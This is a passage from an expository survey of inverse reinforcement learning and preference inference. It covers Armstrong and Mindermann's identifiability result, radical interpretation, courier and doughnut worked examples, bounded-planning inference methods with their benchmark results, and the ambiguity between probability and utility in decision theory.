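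Similarly, physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, but they could always replace both with a single "law" that lists everything that happens. Few people would conclude from this that simplicity is useless for finding the laws of nature, so the argument against relying on simplicity may prove too much.

One argument for the conjecture is that a reasonable account, unlike the degenerate pairs, specifies how far each action falls short of the best one. It counts paying more for chocolate because of one's social security number as a mistake, but not paying more because the chocolate is better. Armstrong and Mindermann note that this shortfall is zero everywhere for the indifferent and greedy pairs, and constant for the anti-greedy pair. A reasonable account has to specify a complicated pattern of mistakes as well as the behaviour, so it must be longer than a program for the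 behaviour alone, unless some short rule extracts the mistakes from the behaviour.

The dispute is now about whether a short rule can pick out the reasonable account of an agent's wants and planning from its policy. One can if that account is among the shortest programs that generate the policy. For example, if only 1,000 programs of that length or less generate it, ten bits are enough to pick out any one of them. Nobody has found such a rule for people, but nobody has had a complete human policy to work from either, so the failure is weak evidence that none exists. Human behaviour may also come from many interacting processes, and the shortest program for it may not divide into wants and planning at all. Someone would then have to decide which parts to count as wants on grounds other than simplicity.

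The parallel with physics fails for signs. Two negations that cancel out in the laws of nature leave every prediction unchanged, so a physicist loses nothing by including them. But a helper uses the reward function without the agent's planner, so a wrong sign would lead it to harm the agent. This part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture and seems to be the strongest reason to think that simplicity is not enough.

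### Why unlimited data would not help

Paul Christiano, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, discusses systems that would observe what a user says and does, infer the user's preferences and try to improve the world accordingly. To set aside practical obstacles, he then supposes that the observer has unlimited computation and a table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. Even then, Christiano considers the problem of finding any reasonable approximation to what the person wants wide open.

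The model that best fits a person's behaviour is a perfect imitation of the person, including their mistakes. To do better than the person, a helper has to know which parts of the behaviour to discard, which requires a model of the person's errors. Even with better data, the helper can't pick out the right model of error by comparing accuracy, because each one fits the observed behaviour equally well when combined with a suitable reward function.

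Someone who saves very little for retirement may care much less about her life at 70 than at 40, or she may care about both equally and keep putting off the paperwork. A helper should leave her alone in the first case and enrol her in a pension in the second. A table of how much she would save at every income and interest rate wouldn't reveal which case applies, and neither would adding more rows.

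Christiano accepts that simple models of error work in narrow tasks where people are close to rational, such as driving from one point to another, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that describing how people depart from the rational pursuit of fixed goals is no easier than describing their behaviour completely. This judgement is unproven, and a helper may not need a full description of those departures. For example, someone who knows only that a courier has misread a road sign can still save the courier a few minutes.

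### Charity and radical interpretation

Philosophers faced a version of this problem in which the observer doesn't understand the agent's language either. Quine imagined a translator who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that the word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and that the speaker's agreement or disagreement can't show which is meant, since one is never present without the other. Quine concluded that no fact makes either translation the right one.

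His student Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out a stranger's beliefs and meanings together. His answer relied on a principle of charity, under which the interpreter assumes that the stranger is largely rational and has mostly true beliefs. Without this assumption, an interpreter could assign almost any meaning to a sentence by attributing odd enough beliefs to the speaker.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, extended the problem to desires. He supposed that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means. Two of his six principles link Karl's beliefs and desires to his behaviour and circumstances:

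- The Rationalization Principle requires the beliefs and desires we attribute to Karl to give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each action has the highest expected utility of those available to him.
- The Principle of Charity requires us to attribute to Karl the beliefs and desires he ought to have, which in our opinion are roughly the ones we would have in his place.

Lewis quotes Davidson's aim of finding a person "consistent, a believer of truths, and a lover of the good", but allows more for the person's circumstances. If Karl, the person being interpreted, had misleading evidence, we should attribute to him the errors we would have made with the same evidence. His upbringing may also have changed his tastes, for example by teaching him to like raw eel.

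The Rationalization Principle excludes the courier who wants nothing, since that courier has no reason to turn north, and the courier who dislikes every turn it makes. It does not exclude the greedy courier, who values each turn for its own sake and is therefore rational to make it. Charity excludes the greedy courier, because hardly anyone cares about turning north at one junction and east at the next for no further purpose. Charity also limits the beliefs an interpreter can use to explain a turn. A courier bound for shop B has a good reason to go north if it thinks the east road is closed, but the interpreter should attribute this belief to it only if the courier has seen or heard something to suggest the closure.

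Lewis expects a person to fit these principles only for the most part, which allows for mistakes but does not specify how many. He accepts that different compromises between the principles may be equally good, perhaps for a compulsive thief with confused desires. But he refuses to believe that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he writes, it would show that we had not yet found all the constraints.

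Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude that the observer needs an assumption that can't be derived from behaviour, about which reward functions are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They call this a normative assumption and compare their result to Hume's argument that no set of facts implies what ought to be. Lewis, by contrast, thinks his principles are common-sense platitudes that help define the words "belief" and "desire". On his view, someone who described a courier as loving lateness and always choosing what it loves least would be misusing those words.

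Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that these principles are still not enough. Lewis relied on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which an agent's preferences determine only the product of probability and utility. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson give the example of Karla, who is considering two possibilities, that it snows in London and she has a successful career, and that it snows in Copenhagen and she has a successful career. Two interpreters could disagree about how probable she thinks each possibility is and how much she values it.

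| | London: probability × utility | Copenhagen: probability × utility |
|---|---|---|
| First interpreter | 0.30 × 2.00 = 0.60 | 0.32 × 1.50 = 0.48 |
| Second interpreter | 0.42 × 1.43 = 0.60 | 0.416 × 1.15 = 0.48 |

Utility here is measured relative to how well Karla expects things to go in general. As long as she considers nothing as bad as −5, the second interpreter can adjust all her other probabilities and utilities in the same way without changing any of her preferences. The two interpreters would then agree about every choice Karla would ever make but disagree about which of the possibilities she thinks more likely, even though both assume she is perfectly rational.

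Other decision theories can remove this ambiguity, but according to Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, they either demand more consistency than real people have or use information that an interpreter with only physical facts could not obtain. They also note that three interpreters with different beliefs and desires would probably interpret Karla charitably in three different ways, so charity may not resolve the ambiguity.

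### Assumptions that break the tie

The mildest assumption is that the agent is close to rational, and the observer need not be certain of it. An observer who gives a beta of 1 a probability of 95% and a beta of −1 a probability of 5% gets a posterior of 0.74 for shop A after a turn north, only slightly less than the 0.77 they would get by ruling out negative betas. The drawback is that systematic mistakes look like preferences. If a courier bound for shop B goes north every morning out of habit, the observer becomes more confident in shop A each time. Assuming near-rationality also does not rule out the greedy pair, because that courier makes no mistakes by its own standards. To exclude that pair, the observer needs a further assumption about the rewards, for example that couriers care about destinations and delays but not about individual turns.

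An observer can learn about the planner directly by watching tasks where the goal is known. If the depot's records show that ten parcels were for shop A, and the courier turned north with nine of them, the odds favour a beta of 1 over a beta of −1 by almost nine million to one. The observer can then use that beta for parcels with unknown addresses. This assumes that the known goal really was the agent's goal, although a courier paid by the hour may not want to arrive quickly. It also assumes that the agent plans in the same way elsewhere, although someone who is good at finding routes may be bad at choosing a pension. Observers who have no known-goal tasks for the agent they care about may have to assume that it plans in the same way as other agents. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, wrote that he had stated his own problem too individualistically by asking about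 Karl alone.

The agent can also report its mistakes. Suppose couriers admit to a wrong turn 80% of the time after making one, and claim to have made one 5% of the time when they haven't. If a courier turns north and then says it was a mistake, the posterior for shop A falls from 0.77 to 0.17. But speech is behaviour too, and a complete policy already includes everything the agent would say. The report is evidence only because the observer assumes that couriers are fairly honest and know their own minds. If they reported wrong turns equally often whether or not they had made one, the posterior would stay at 0.77. People's reports about themselves are not always reliable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions can change how people assess their own values, and that people have blind spots about their own biases.

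Other people's judgements are a further source of evidence. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person is acting irrationally. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they didn't learn from observation alone. An observer could collect such judgements and look for a planner and a reward function that fit them. The result would include any errors that people share, such as underestimating habit. It would also depend on whom the observer asked, because Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. And there is little reason to trust these judgements about an agent that is very unlike a person.

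Finally, an observer may be able to look inside the agent. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, kings over tens, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. That is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand and gives the money to whoever has the better cards. She may want to win the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win. These two reward functions are negatives of each other, but calling makes sense under either one, depending on how Alice estimates her chances.

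Knowing Alice's decision procedure could settle whether she wants the money or wants Bob to win. If she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, she wants the money. If she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls when it is below a half, she wants Bob to win. But the observer has to be sure that the quantity labelled as the chance of winning really is that chance. If Alice is a computer program, the programmer could have misnamed it. A brain has no labels, so an observer would first have to work out which of its activity represents the cards, Bob or the money, and that would take further assumptions.

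## Inferring goals and planning limits together

An observer who doesn't know how an agent plans can list several possible planners, give each a prior, and infer the planner and the goal together. The observer has to leave out planners that pursue what the agent likes least, because behaviour alone can't rule them out. Apart from that assumption, the observer doesn't have to decide in advance whether the agent is careful or careless.

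Suppose shop A is behind a locked gate and the key hangs in the depot. A courier walks up to the gate without the key. If the courier is going to A and is a full planner, who thinks through the whole trip before leaving, the probability of this is only 0.05. It is 0.7 if the courier is going to A but is short-sighted, thinking only a few steps ahead and heading for whatever looks closest to the shop. One route to shop B also passes the gate but doesn't require the key. Couriers going to B take that route with probability 0.2, however well they plan.

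If the two shops are equally likely and the observer assumes a full planner, the posterior for shop A is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.2), or 0.20. The observer concludes that the courier is probably going to shop B, since someone going to shop A would have brought the key.

Now suppose the observer thinks that 20% of couriers are short-sighted, whichever shop they are going to.

| Planner and goal | Prior | Probability of reaching the gate without the key | Product |
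|---|---|---|---|
| Full planner, shop A | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Short-sighted, shop A | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Full planner, shop B | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Short-sighted, shop B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The products add up to 0.19, and the two rows for shop A contribute 0.09 of that, so the posterior for shop A is 0.47. The probability that the courier is short-sighted has also risen, from 0.20 to 0.47. If the observer's prior on short-sightedness had been above 0.23, shop A would now be the more likely destination.

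A trip with a known goal makes the inference much stronger. Suppose the depot has a record of the same courier walking to the gate without the key while carrying a parcel for shop A. That mistake raises the probability of short-sightedness from 0.20 to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.04), or 0.78. If the courier next arrives at the gate without the key and with a parcel for an unknown shop, the posterior for shop A is 0.74. If the courier had fetched the key on the earlier trip, the posterior would be 0.33.

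Trips with unknown goals can provide some of the same information. If the courier makes the same walk on two mornings, each with an unknown parcel, the posterior probability of shop A rises to 0.64 for both mornings. The second walk changes the observer's view of the first because it is evidence that the courier is short-sighted.

The difference matters to someone who could bring the key. Suppose bringing it takes the helper three minutes and saves the courier ten if the courier wants to reach shop A. A helper who assumed the courier was a full planner would expect to save two minutes and would not bring it. A helper who allowed for short-sightedness would expect to save 4.7 minutes and would bring it.

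The observer could also explain the mistake by keeping the Boltzmann rule and lowering beta. But a low beta makes all mistakes that lose the same amount of utility more likely, including ones that even a short-sighted courier would foresee. A short-sighted planner goes wrong only when the problem lies beyond the number of steps it looks ahead, and it is likely to make the same mistake again in the same situation. To use this pattern, the observer needs a model of how the agent's planning falls short.

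### Naming the bias

One option is to list biases that psychologists have already described. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for hyperbolic discounting. Their agents choose by the Boltzmann rule, using this value for each action:

value of action a at delay d = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + expected value of the next action at delay d + 1

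Here U(s, a) is the utility of taking action a in state s. To calculate the last term, the agent must predict its own next action. A naive agent, like the one who joined the gym and went home, predicts it with a delay of d + 1, as if today's discounts would still apply. A sophisticated agent predicts it correctly, with a delay of 0.

In their main example, Alice sets off along the shortest path to a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to another branch nearer her starting point. Suppose doughnuts are worth 10 to her when she arrives and −4 one step later, while the café is worth 2 and then 10. Without discounting, the doughnuts are worth 6 and the café 12. If the discount rate k is 1, the value she places on each changes as she walks.

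| Where Alice is | Doughnuts | Café |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, 4 steps from the nearer branch and 7 from the café | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| On the way, 1 step from the other branch and 3 from the café | 3.67 | 2.50 |

A naive Alice therefore starts towards the café and gives in when she is close to the doughnuts. An observer who knew everything except the café's later reward could infer that this reward is between about 9.8 and 15.8. If it were lower, she would have gone straight to the nearer branch, and if it were higher, she would have resisted. Beth, a sophisticated agent with similar preferences, foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids it.

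Evans and colleagues calculate a joint posterior over the agent's utilities, its beliefs, its value of k, how random its choices are, and whether it is naive, sophisticated or doesn't discount. In one example, an agent eats at the doughnut shop twice and at the café once, taking Beth's longer route to the café. An observer whose model leaves out hyperbolic discounting would infer that the agent prefers doughnuts and treat the café visit as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, and this probability rises if the observer starts out thinking random choices are less likely.

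When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54% said that the agent preferred the café. With a margin of error of 7 percentage points, the true figure could be an even split. Still, people did not simply infer that the agent liked best what it chose most often. In another experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the agent preferred the café and then rated explanations for Alice's or Beth's route. They rated giving in to temptation and avoiding it highest. People who had no such evidence, and who didn't know what the agent believed, more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation, because temptation fits only a narrow range of utilities. Like the maze results, these measure agreement with human judges, not accuracy.

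An observer can add other biases to the list in the same way. Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, use an agent's actions to infer which objects it tends to notice. A driver who brakes late for a cyclist may not have noticed the cyclist, but an observer using standard inverse reinforcement learning might conclude that the driver cares little about the cyclist's safety. They applied the method to simulated drivers in recorded traffic scenes, so how well it would work on people's own choices is still unknown.

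### Limiting the search

An observer can also model why planning fails. Working out a complete plan often takes too much effort, so an agent may plan part of the way, act, and then plan again. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, describe such an agent in four steps:

1. The agent draws a planning budget at random, which is the number of states it will examine.
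2. It searches forward from its current state. For each state it could examine next, it adds the cost of getting there to a rough estimate of the remaining cost, called a heuristic. If the total is f, it picks that state with probability proportional to exp(−f/γ), where a higher γ makes the search more random.
3. When the budget runs out, the agent follows the path to the last state it picked.
4. At the end of that path, or if something unexpected happens, it draws a new budget and searches again.

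If the courier's heuristic is the straight-line distance to the shop, the locked gate looks like a good step toward shop A. A short search may well end there, while a longer one would show that the courier can't get through. The courier's 0.7 and 0.05 could come from running this planner many times with a small budget and many times with a large one.

The observer's algorithm, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, keeps a set of hypotheses about what the agent is doing. Each hypothesis consists of a goal and as much of a plan as the observer has needed so far.

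1. The observer draws goals from the prior and starts each hypothesis with an empty plan.
2. When a new observation arrives, the observer runs the agent's planner for any hypothesis whose plan has run out. The other hypotheses continue with the plans they have.
3. The observer multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability of the new observation under that hypothesis.
4. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the observer drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones.
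5. The posterior probability of a goal is its share of the total weight.

Suppose the observer starts with 100 hypotheses for each shop, and the courier reaches the gate without the key in 18 of those for shop A and 20 of those for shop B. If the observer can see exactly where the courier is, only these 38 hypotheses remain, and the posterior for shop A is 18/38, or 0.47. This matches the earlier result, but the observer didn't have to calculate the probability of every possible route.

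When the agent does something that no surviving hypothesis predicted, the observer can optionally propose a different goal or a new plan. It prefers goals that look close to the agent's current position, and it starts the new plan from around the point where the old one stopped matching the agent's actions. It then accepts or rejects the proposal by a rule similar to the one in Ramachandran and Amir's PolicyWalk. This can bring back a goal that the observer discarded too early.

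The observer does less computation mainly because it plans only as far ahead as the agent seems to have planned. By contrast, with the earlier kind of Boltzmann model, the observer must compute the value of every action for every goal before it can interpret the first step.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the algorithm on simulated agents in four domains: driving a passenger by taxi, fetching one of three gems from behind locked doors, spelling one of five words with blocks, and attacking computer servers in one of 20 ways. They compared it with two baselines, both versions of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning that assumed a Boltzmann-rational agent. The ordinary baseline estimated the value of each action by sampling states at random. The oracle baseline sampled only states that appear in the test paths, which an observer couldn't know in advance. The table shows how often each method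 ranked the true goal first after a quarter and after three quarters of the agent's path.

| Domain | Plan search | Ordinary baseline | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 53%, then 67% | 33%, then 92% | 42%, then 86% |
| Gems | 74%, then 74% | 33%, then 33% | 44%, then 80% |
| Words | 78%, then 91% | 42%, then 56% | 73%, then 96% |
| Servers | 65%, then 87% | 5%, then 5% | 94%, then 100% |

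Plan search did better than the ordinary baseline everywhere except late in the taxi trips. For gems and servers, the ordinary baseline did no better than chance because 250,000 rounds of sampling were too few to find useful values. These results show how hard it is to plan for every state in advance, but they are weak evidence about whether the Boltzmann rule describes agents badly. The oracle baseline is a better test of that. It did worse than plan search after a quarter of the path in three domains, but better after three quarters in all four.

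Three quarters of the way through the server attacks, the oracle baseline always ranked the true goal first but gave it an average probability of only 53%, compared with 87% for plan search. Plan search models mistakes as errors in planning rather than in each separate action, so a few actions can provide strong evidence for a plan.

The average computing time for each observed step, in seconds, includes the work done before the first observation.

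| Domain | Plan search | Ordinary baseline | Oracle baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 2.6 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Gems | 0.86 | 154 | 7.0 |
| Words | 4.2 | 64 | 2.1 |
| Servers | 28 | 1,069 | 6.0 |

Plan search ran on a slower computer than the baselines and in a different programming language, so small differences in running time mean little. The number of states each method visited is a fairer measure. For gems, plan search visited about 2,100 states, the ordinary baseline 250,000 and the oracle 10,000.

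Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also adapted Ramírez and Geffner's method, which compares the costs of whole plans. This was generally the most accurate method, and late in the paths it beat plan search in every domain. But it took up to 30 times as long, because it has to find a new optimal plan for every goal after every step. It also assumes that the agent can still reach its goal. In one maze, an agent who wants the blue gem uses its only key on the nearest door and gets stuck. Plan search correctly identifies the blue gem, but the cost comparison gives all three gems the same probability. An observer who wants to infer goals accurately and has plenty of time may do better with the cost comparison, unless the agent can make mistakes that it can't undo.

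Few of the test domains allowed such failures, so the averages don't reflect the main advantage of plan search. A small comparison with human judgements shows it better. Eight people (five according to the supplement, eight according to the main text) watched ten paths through the gem mazes, six of which included notable mistakes. The correlation with people's average judgements was 0.89 for plan search and 0.51 for the oracle baseline. When an agent turned back for a key it had passed, people quickly switched to the gem that needed the key. The Boltzmann model switched slowly, because it treats walking back as a series of small accidents that could happen with any goal.

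### When the assumed search is wrong

An observer is unlikely to know an agent's planning budget or heuristic exactly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore changed the agents but not the observer's assumptions. The table shows how often plan search ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path.

| Agent | Gems | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Same planner as the observer assumed | 73% | 87% |
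| Much smaller planning budgets | 53% | 70% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 58% | 82% |
| Optimal | 80% | 80% |
| People | 79% | 73% |

The goals of agents with small budgets were hard to infer, partly because these agents acted almost at random. When the agents' heuristic for spelling words only counted the conditions still to be met, accuracy fell to 43%, and it was no higher when the observer assumed the correct heuristic. When the agents used a better heuristic than the observer assumed, accuracy for gems rose to 90%.

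The last row is the most useful evidence about real agents. Five people were assigned goals and chose their own actions, so the observer's answers could be checked against the true goals, unlike in the comparisons with human judges. Accuracy was well above the chance levels of 33% and 20%. But this was a pilot study in two simple puzzles, and the observer knew the full list of possible goals.

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) added two other kinds of mistake. An agent can temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, for example by spelling "paer" when it means to spell "pear". It can also plan the right action but do something else, like dropping a block in the wrong place. The resulting model's correlation with human judgements was 0.87 for 18 people who watched agents fetch gems and 0.86 for 27 who watched agents spell words.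 These correlations were higher overall than those for a Boltzmann model or for versions that left out one kind of mistake.

How closely each model matches people depends on the kind of mistake. After the agent stacked "paer", people remained confident that it wanted "pear", while the Boltzmann model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". But simpler models did slightly better where they already allowed for the agents' mistakes. In the gem mazes, the Boltzmann model matched people more closely when the agents' only mistakes were slips in carrying out a plan. It also did well on short-sighted mistakes in spelling, probably because the agents could undo them in one or two actions. A search model seems most worthwhile when mistakes last many actions or can't be undone.

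People may be able to infer an agent's goal despite a mistake without classifying the mistake. Participants noticed 81% of mistakes in the gem mazes and 70% in the spelling task, but they correctly identified slips of action only 20% of the time.

### Inferring how much the agent plans

The search model above draws budgets from a fixed distribution. If some agents plan more than others, the observer can infer each agent's distribution along with its goals. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, illustrate the idea with an agent who prefers an orange star to a blue one. It goes to the orange star when the route is easy to find. When the walls make an equally long route harder to find, it settles for the blue star. No reward function makes all this behaviour optimal. The Boltzmann rule can't explain the change either, because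 the route to the orange star is the same length in both mazes.

If b is the planning budget, the probability of an action is an average over budgets:

P(action | state, rewards) = sum over b of P(b) × P(action | state, rewards, b)

The observer looks for the rewards and the distribution P(b) that best explain the agent's actions. Many planners are anytime algorithms, which improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point, so the observer doesn't have to run them separately for every budget. A search 20 steps deep passes through depths 1 to 19, so a single run gives the agent's choice for all 20 budgets. In the courier example, this run might show that the courier goes to the gate with a budget of up to 4, and to the hook where the key hangs with a larger one.

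Jacob and colleagues first tried this on simulated agents in mazes with five exits. They generated routes from their own model, with search depths of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20. Their method predicted 44% of the agents' next actions in new states, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model and 16% for a model that always searched 20 steps ahead. It recovered the depths almost perfectly, so they attribute the remaining errors to the inferred rewards. Search depth was therefore easier to infer than the agents' rewards, even though the observer's model of planning was correct.

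They next applied the method to a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener has to pick it out. A literal speaker uses the colour's ordinary name. A speaker who thinks further ahead considers how a listener would interpret each description and picks one that will be understood, such as "blue" for a purple that appears beside a more obvious purple. The budget is the number of steps of this reasoning. When they grouped speakers by skill, the method identified the intended colour 84.0% of the time, against 83.9% for the Boltzmann version. When they grouped rounds of the game by difficulty, it did slightly worse, with 82.7% against 83.5%. A model without this reasoning was right 83.3% of the time, so these data provide little evidence about which account of planning is better. The inferred budgets look sensible, because the weakest players appeared to be entirely literal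 and the stronger ones only partly so.

In chess, the budget is the number of positions a player examines. The method predicted 44.2% of people's moves, compared with 43.8% for a model that varied how players explore instead of how long they search. The inferred budgets rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed for each move, as one would expect if they measured real thinking. But the goal of winning was already known, and Jacob and colleagues learned the value of each position from other games before they estimated the budgets. The results therefore support inferring how much people plan when their goal is known, but leave open how well one can infer both the goal and the amount of planning.

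Further evidence suggests that people's search depth varies. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026), which compares people with language models in the same board game, reports that earlier researchers inferred that people look four to six moves ahead, and further if they are more expert. People seem to plan less in unfamiliar games. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) finds that a model with very little search explains people's moves, and their predictions of others' moves, better than models that search deeply. An observer who estimates how much a person plans from a familiar game could therefore overestimate how much they plan in a new one.

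*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) allows planning depth to change from state to state while the reward function stays the same. Beyond the chosen depth, the agent relies on values it has learned from past outcomes. This assumption draws on a 2016 study by Keramati and colleagues, in which a mixture of planning depths fitted people's choices in a three-stage task better than any single strategy. But if depth can change at every state, an observer can attribute almost any mistake to shallow planning, so each choice provides less evidence about the agent's goal. Requiring depth to depend on something observable, such as time pressure, would limit this problem.

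Limits on planning can also come from the body. *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026) models agents that have to work out how to move objects. In one task, participants saw an agent's action and judged which of two arrangements it was trying to achieve. The model's correlation with participants' judgements of goals and actions was 0.88, higher than for the alternatives.

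### Learning the planner from data

All these models require the observer to know roughly what kind of mistakes the agent makes. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner instead. They trained a neural network to take a map and a reward function and return a policy that matches the agent's. The observer can then hold the network fixed and adjust the rewards for a new task until the network reproduces what the agent did there.

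To avoid the explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem allows, Shah and colleagues assume that the agent plans in the same way in all similar tasks. This isn't enough, because an agent that seeks rewards and one that avoids their negatives would still look the same. They therefore add one of two further assumptions:

- The observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks, and trains the network on those before inferring the rest.
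- The agent is close to optimal. The observer first trains the network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the network and the rewards together to fit the real agent.

They tested both versions on 12 kinds of simulated agent in small mazes. Six were an optimal agent, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted agent, and agents that were overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would take them. The other six were the same agents with Boltzmann noise added. The table shows, for each method, the share of the possible reward that a perfect planner would get using the inferred rewards, averaged over all 12 agents.

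| How the observer obtained the network | Share of the possible reward |
|---|---|
| Trained it on optimal agents only | 67% |
| Trained it on Boltzmann-rational agents only | 80% |
| Learned it from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Started from optimal agents, then adjusted it | 86% |
| Started from nothing and learned it with the rewards | 3% |

Learning the planner was better on average than assuming the wrong one. The benefit was clearest for hyperbolic discounters with noisy choices, where learning from known rewards achieved about 98%, compared with about 76% for assuming the agents were Boltzmann-rational. For biased agents without noise, learning often made little difference, because these agents usually still reached the best square in the maze, and knowing where that square is was enough to collect most of the reward.

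The network was a poor planner. When the agent was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98% of the possible reward, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. It also did better on every biased agent without noise. But it recovered only 9% with some of the noisy agents, so an exact planner is safe only if its assumptions about noise are roughly right. Shah and colleagues conclude that observers will need to combine learning with what they already know about human biases, at least until networks can plan more accurately.

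After the walls moved, the version that started from nothing predicted 72% of an optimal agent's actions, while no other version exceeded 64%. But the rewards it inferred were almost useless, because they worked well only with the planner it had found alongside them. An observer who chose the version that best predicted behaviour would therefore have chosen the one that had learned least about what the agent wanted.

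These experiments used 8,000 demonstrations each, all from simulated agents. An observer would rarely have that many from one person.

### Mistakes that still look like preferences

Each approach corrects for the errors it models but may attribute other errors to the agent's preferences. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student misjudged how long the work would take, but an observer who accounts only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing through the night.

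| Approach | A mistake it can miss | What the observer may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Named biases | A student underestimates how long a paper will take | The student enjoys working at night |
| Limited search | A courier takes an old route out of habit, without searching | The courier wants something on that route |
| Planning budget | A courier overestimates every distance across the river, however long they think | The courier dislikes crossing the river |
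| Learned planner, some rewards known | A courier plans well on the known trips but panics when a new parcel is urgent | The courier cares less about urgent parcels |
| Learned planner, assumed near-optimal | A courier makes the same large mistake on every trip | The courier likes the result of the mistake |

The observer can reduce these errors by adding more planners to the list, but then needs more data to tell them apart. It helps to look for situations where two explanations predict different behaviour. If the courier takes the old route out of habit, they will probably ignore a new shortcut whether it bypasses the route or leads to somewhere on it, but if they want something on the route, they should welcome a quicker way to reach it.

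The courier at the gate may have planned the whole trip carefully and left the key behind because they had heard that the gate was open today. An observer who considers only the two planners on the list would probably call this courier short-sighted, and would then expect them to forget the key on other days, when they know that the gate is locked.

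## Inferring beliefs along with preferences

Allowing for what the courier may have heard about the gate makes it harder to infer the courier's preferences, because different combinations of beliefs and preferences can often produce the same plan.

Suppose a shop owner will pay at most 50 to insure her stock against a storm. The policy covers the whole loss, and the observer doesn't know what the stock is worth. If the owner values the policy at her expected loss, she may think there is a 10% chance of losing 500 or a 1% chance of losing 5,000. Both give an expected loss of 50, so her choice fits both explanations equally well.

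The two explanations lead to different predictions once her belief changes. If a forecaster convinces her that the chance of a storm is 2%, she will pay only 10 under the first explanation but 100 under the second. An observer who chose the wrong explanation would be wrong even about whether the amount she pays rises or falls.

### Probability times utility

Bruno de Finetti argued in 1937 that the bets a person is willing to make show how likely they think an event is. The observer could offer the shop owner a ticket that pays 10 if there is a storm. She should pay up to 1 for it if she thinks the chance is 10%, and up to 0.10 if she thinks it is 1%. Once the observer knows how likely she thinks a storm is, the observer can use the price she will pay for insurance to infer how much she would lose in one.

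This works only if 10 is worth as much to her after a storm as it is without one. A storm might also close the shop for a month and leave her short of cash, even if she has insured the stock. If she thinks the chance of a storm is 1%, but money would be worth 11 times as much to her after one, she will also pay exactly 1 for the ticket.

| What might explain the price of 1 | Storm: probability × value of money | No storm: probability × value of money |
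|---|---|---|
| She thinks a storm is fairly likely | 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 | 0.90 × 1 = 0.90 |
| She would need money badly after a storm | 0.01 × 11 = 0.11 | 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 |

Both products in the second row are 1.1 times those in the first. Multiplying everything by the same number doesn't change which option is best, so she would make the same choice about every ticket and insurance policy under either explanation.

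The theory of subjective expected utility, in which an agent weighs outcomes by its own probabilities, has this ambiguity whenever utility can depend on the state of the world:

expected utility of an action = sum over states s of P(s) × U(outcome of the action in s, s)

The observer can multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, divide all the utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. The agent's choices stay the same, because they depend only on the products of probability and utility. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's two interpreters of Karla disagreed in a similar way under Jeffrey's decision theory.

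Leonard Savage's 1954 version of the theory gives each agent a single set of probabilities, but only by treating some outcomes as equally good in every state. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, keep Savage's framework but let utility depend on the event. They find that the agent's preferences still have an expected-utility form but no longer determine the probabilities. They therefore look to economic theory for a reason to choose one set of probabilities.

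Giving the agent new evidence doesn't remove the ambiguity. Suppose the shop owner sees her barometer fall, and she thinks a fall is three times as likely before a storm as at other times. The storm product triples in both rows of the table, so the two explanations still predict the same choices.

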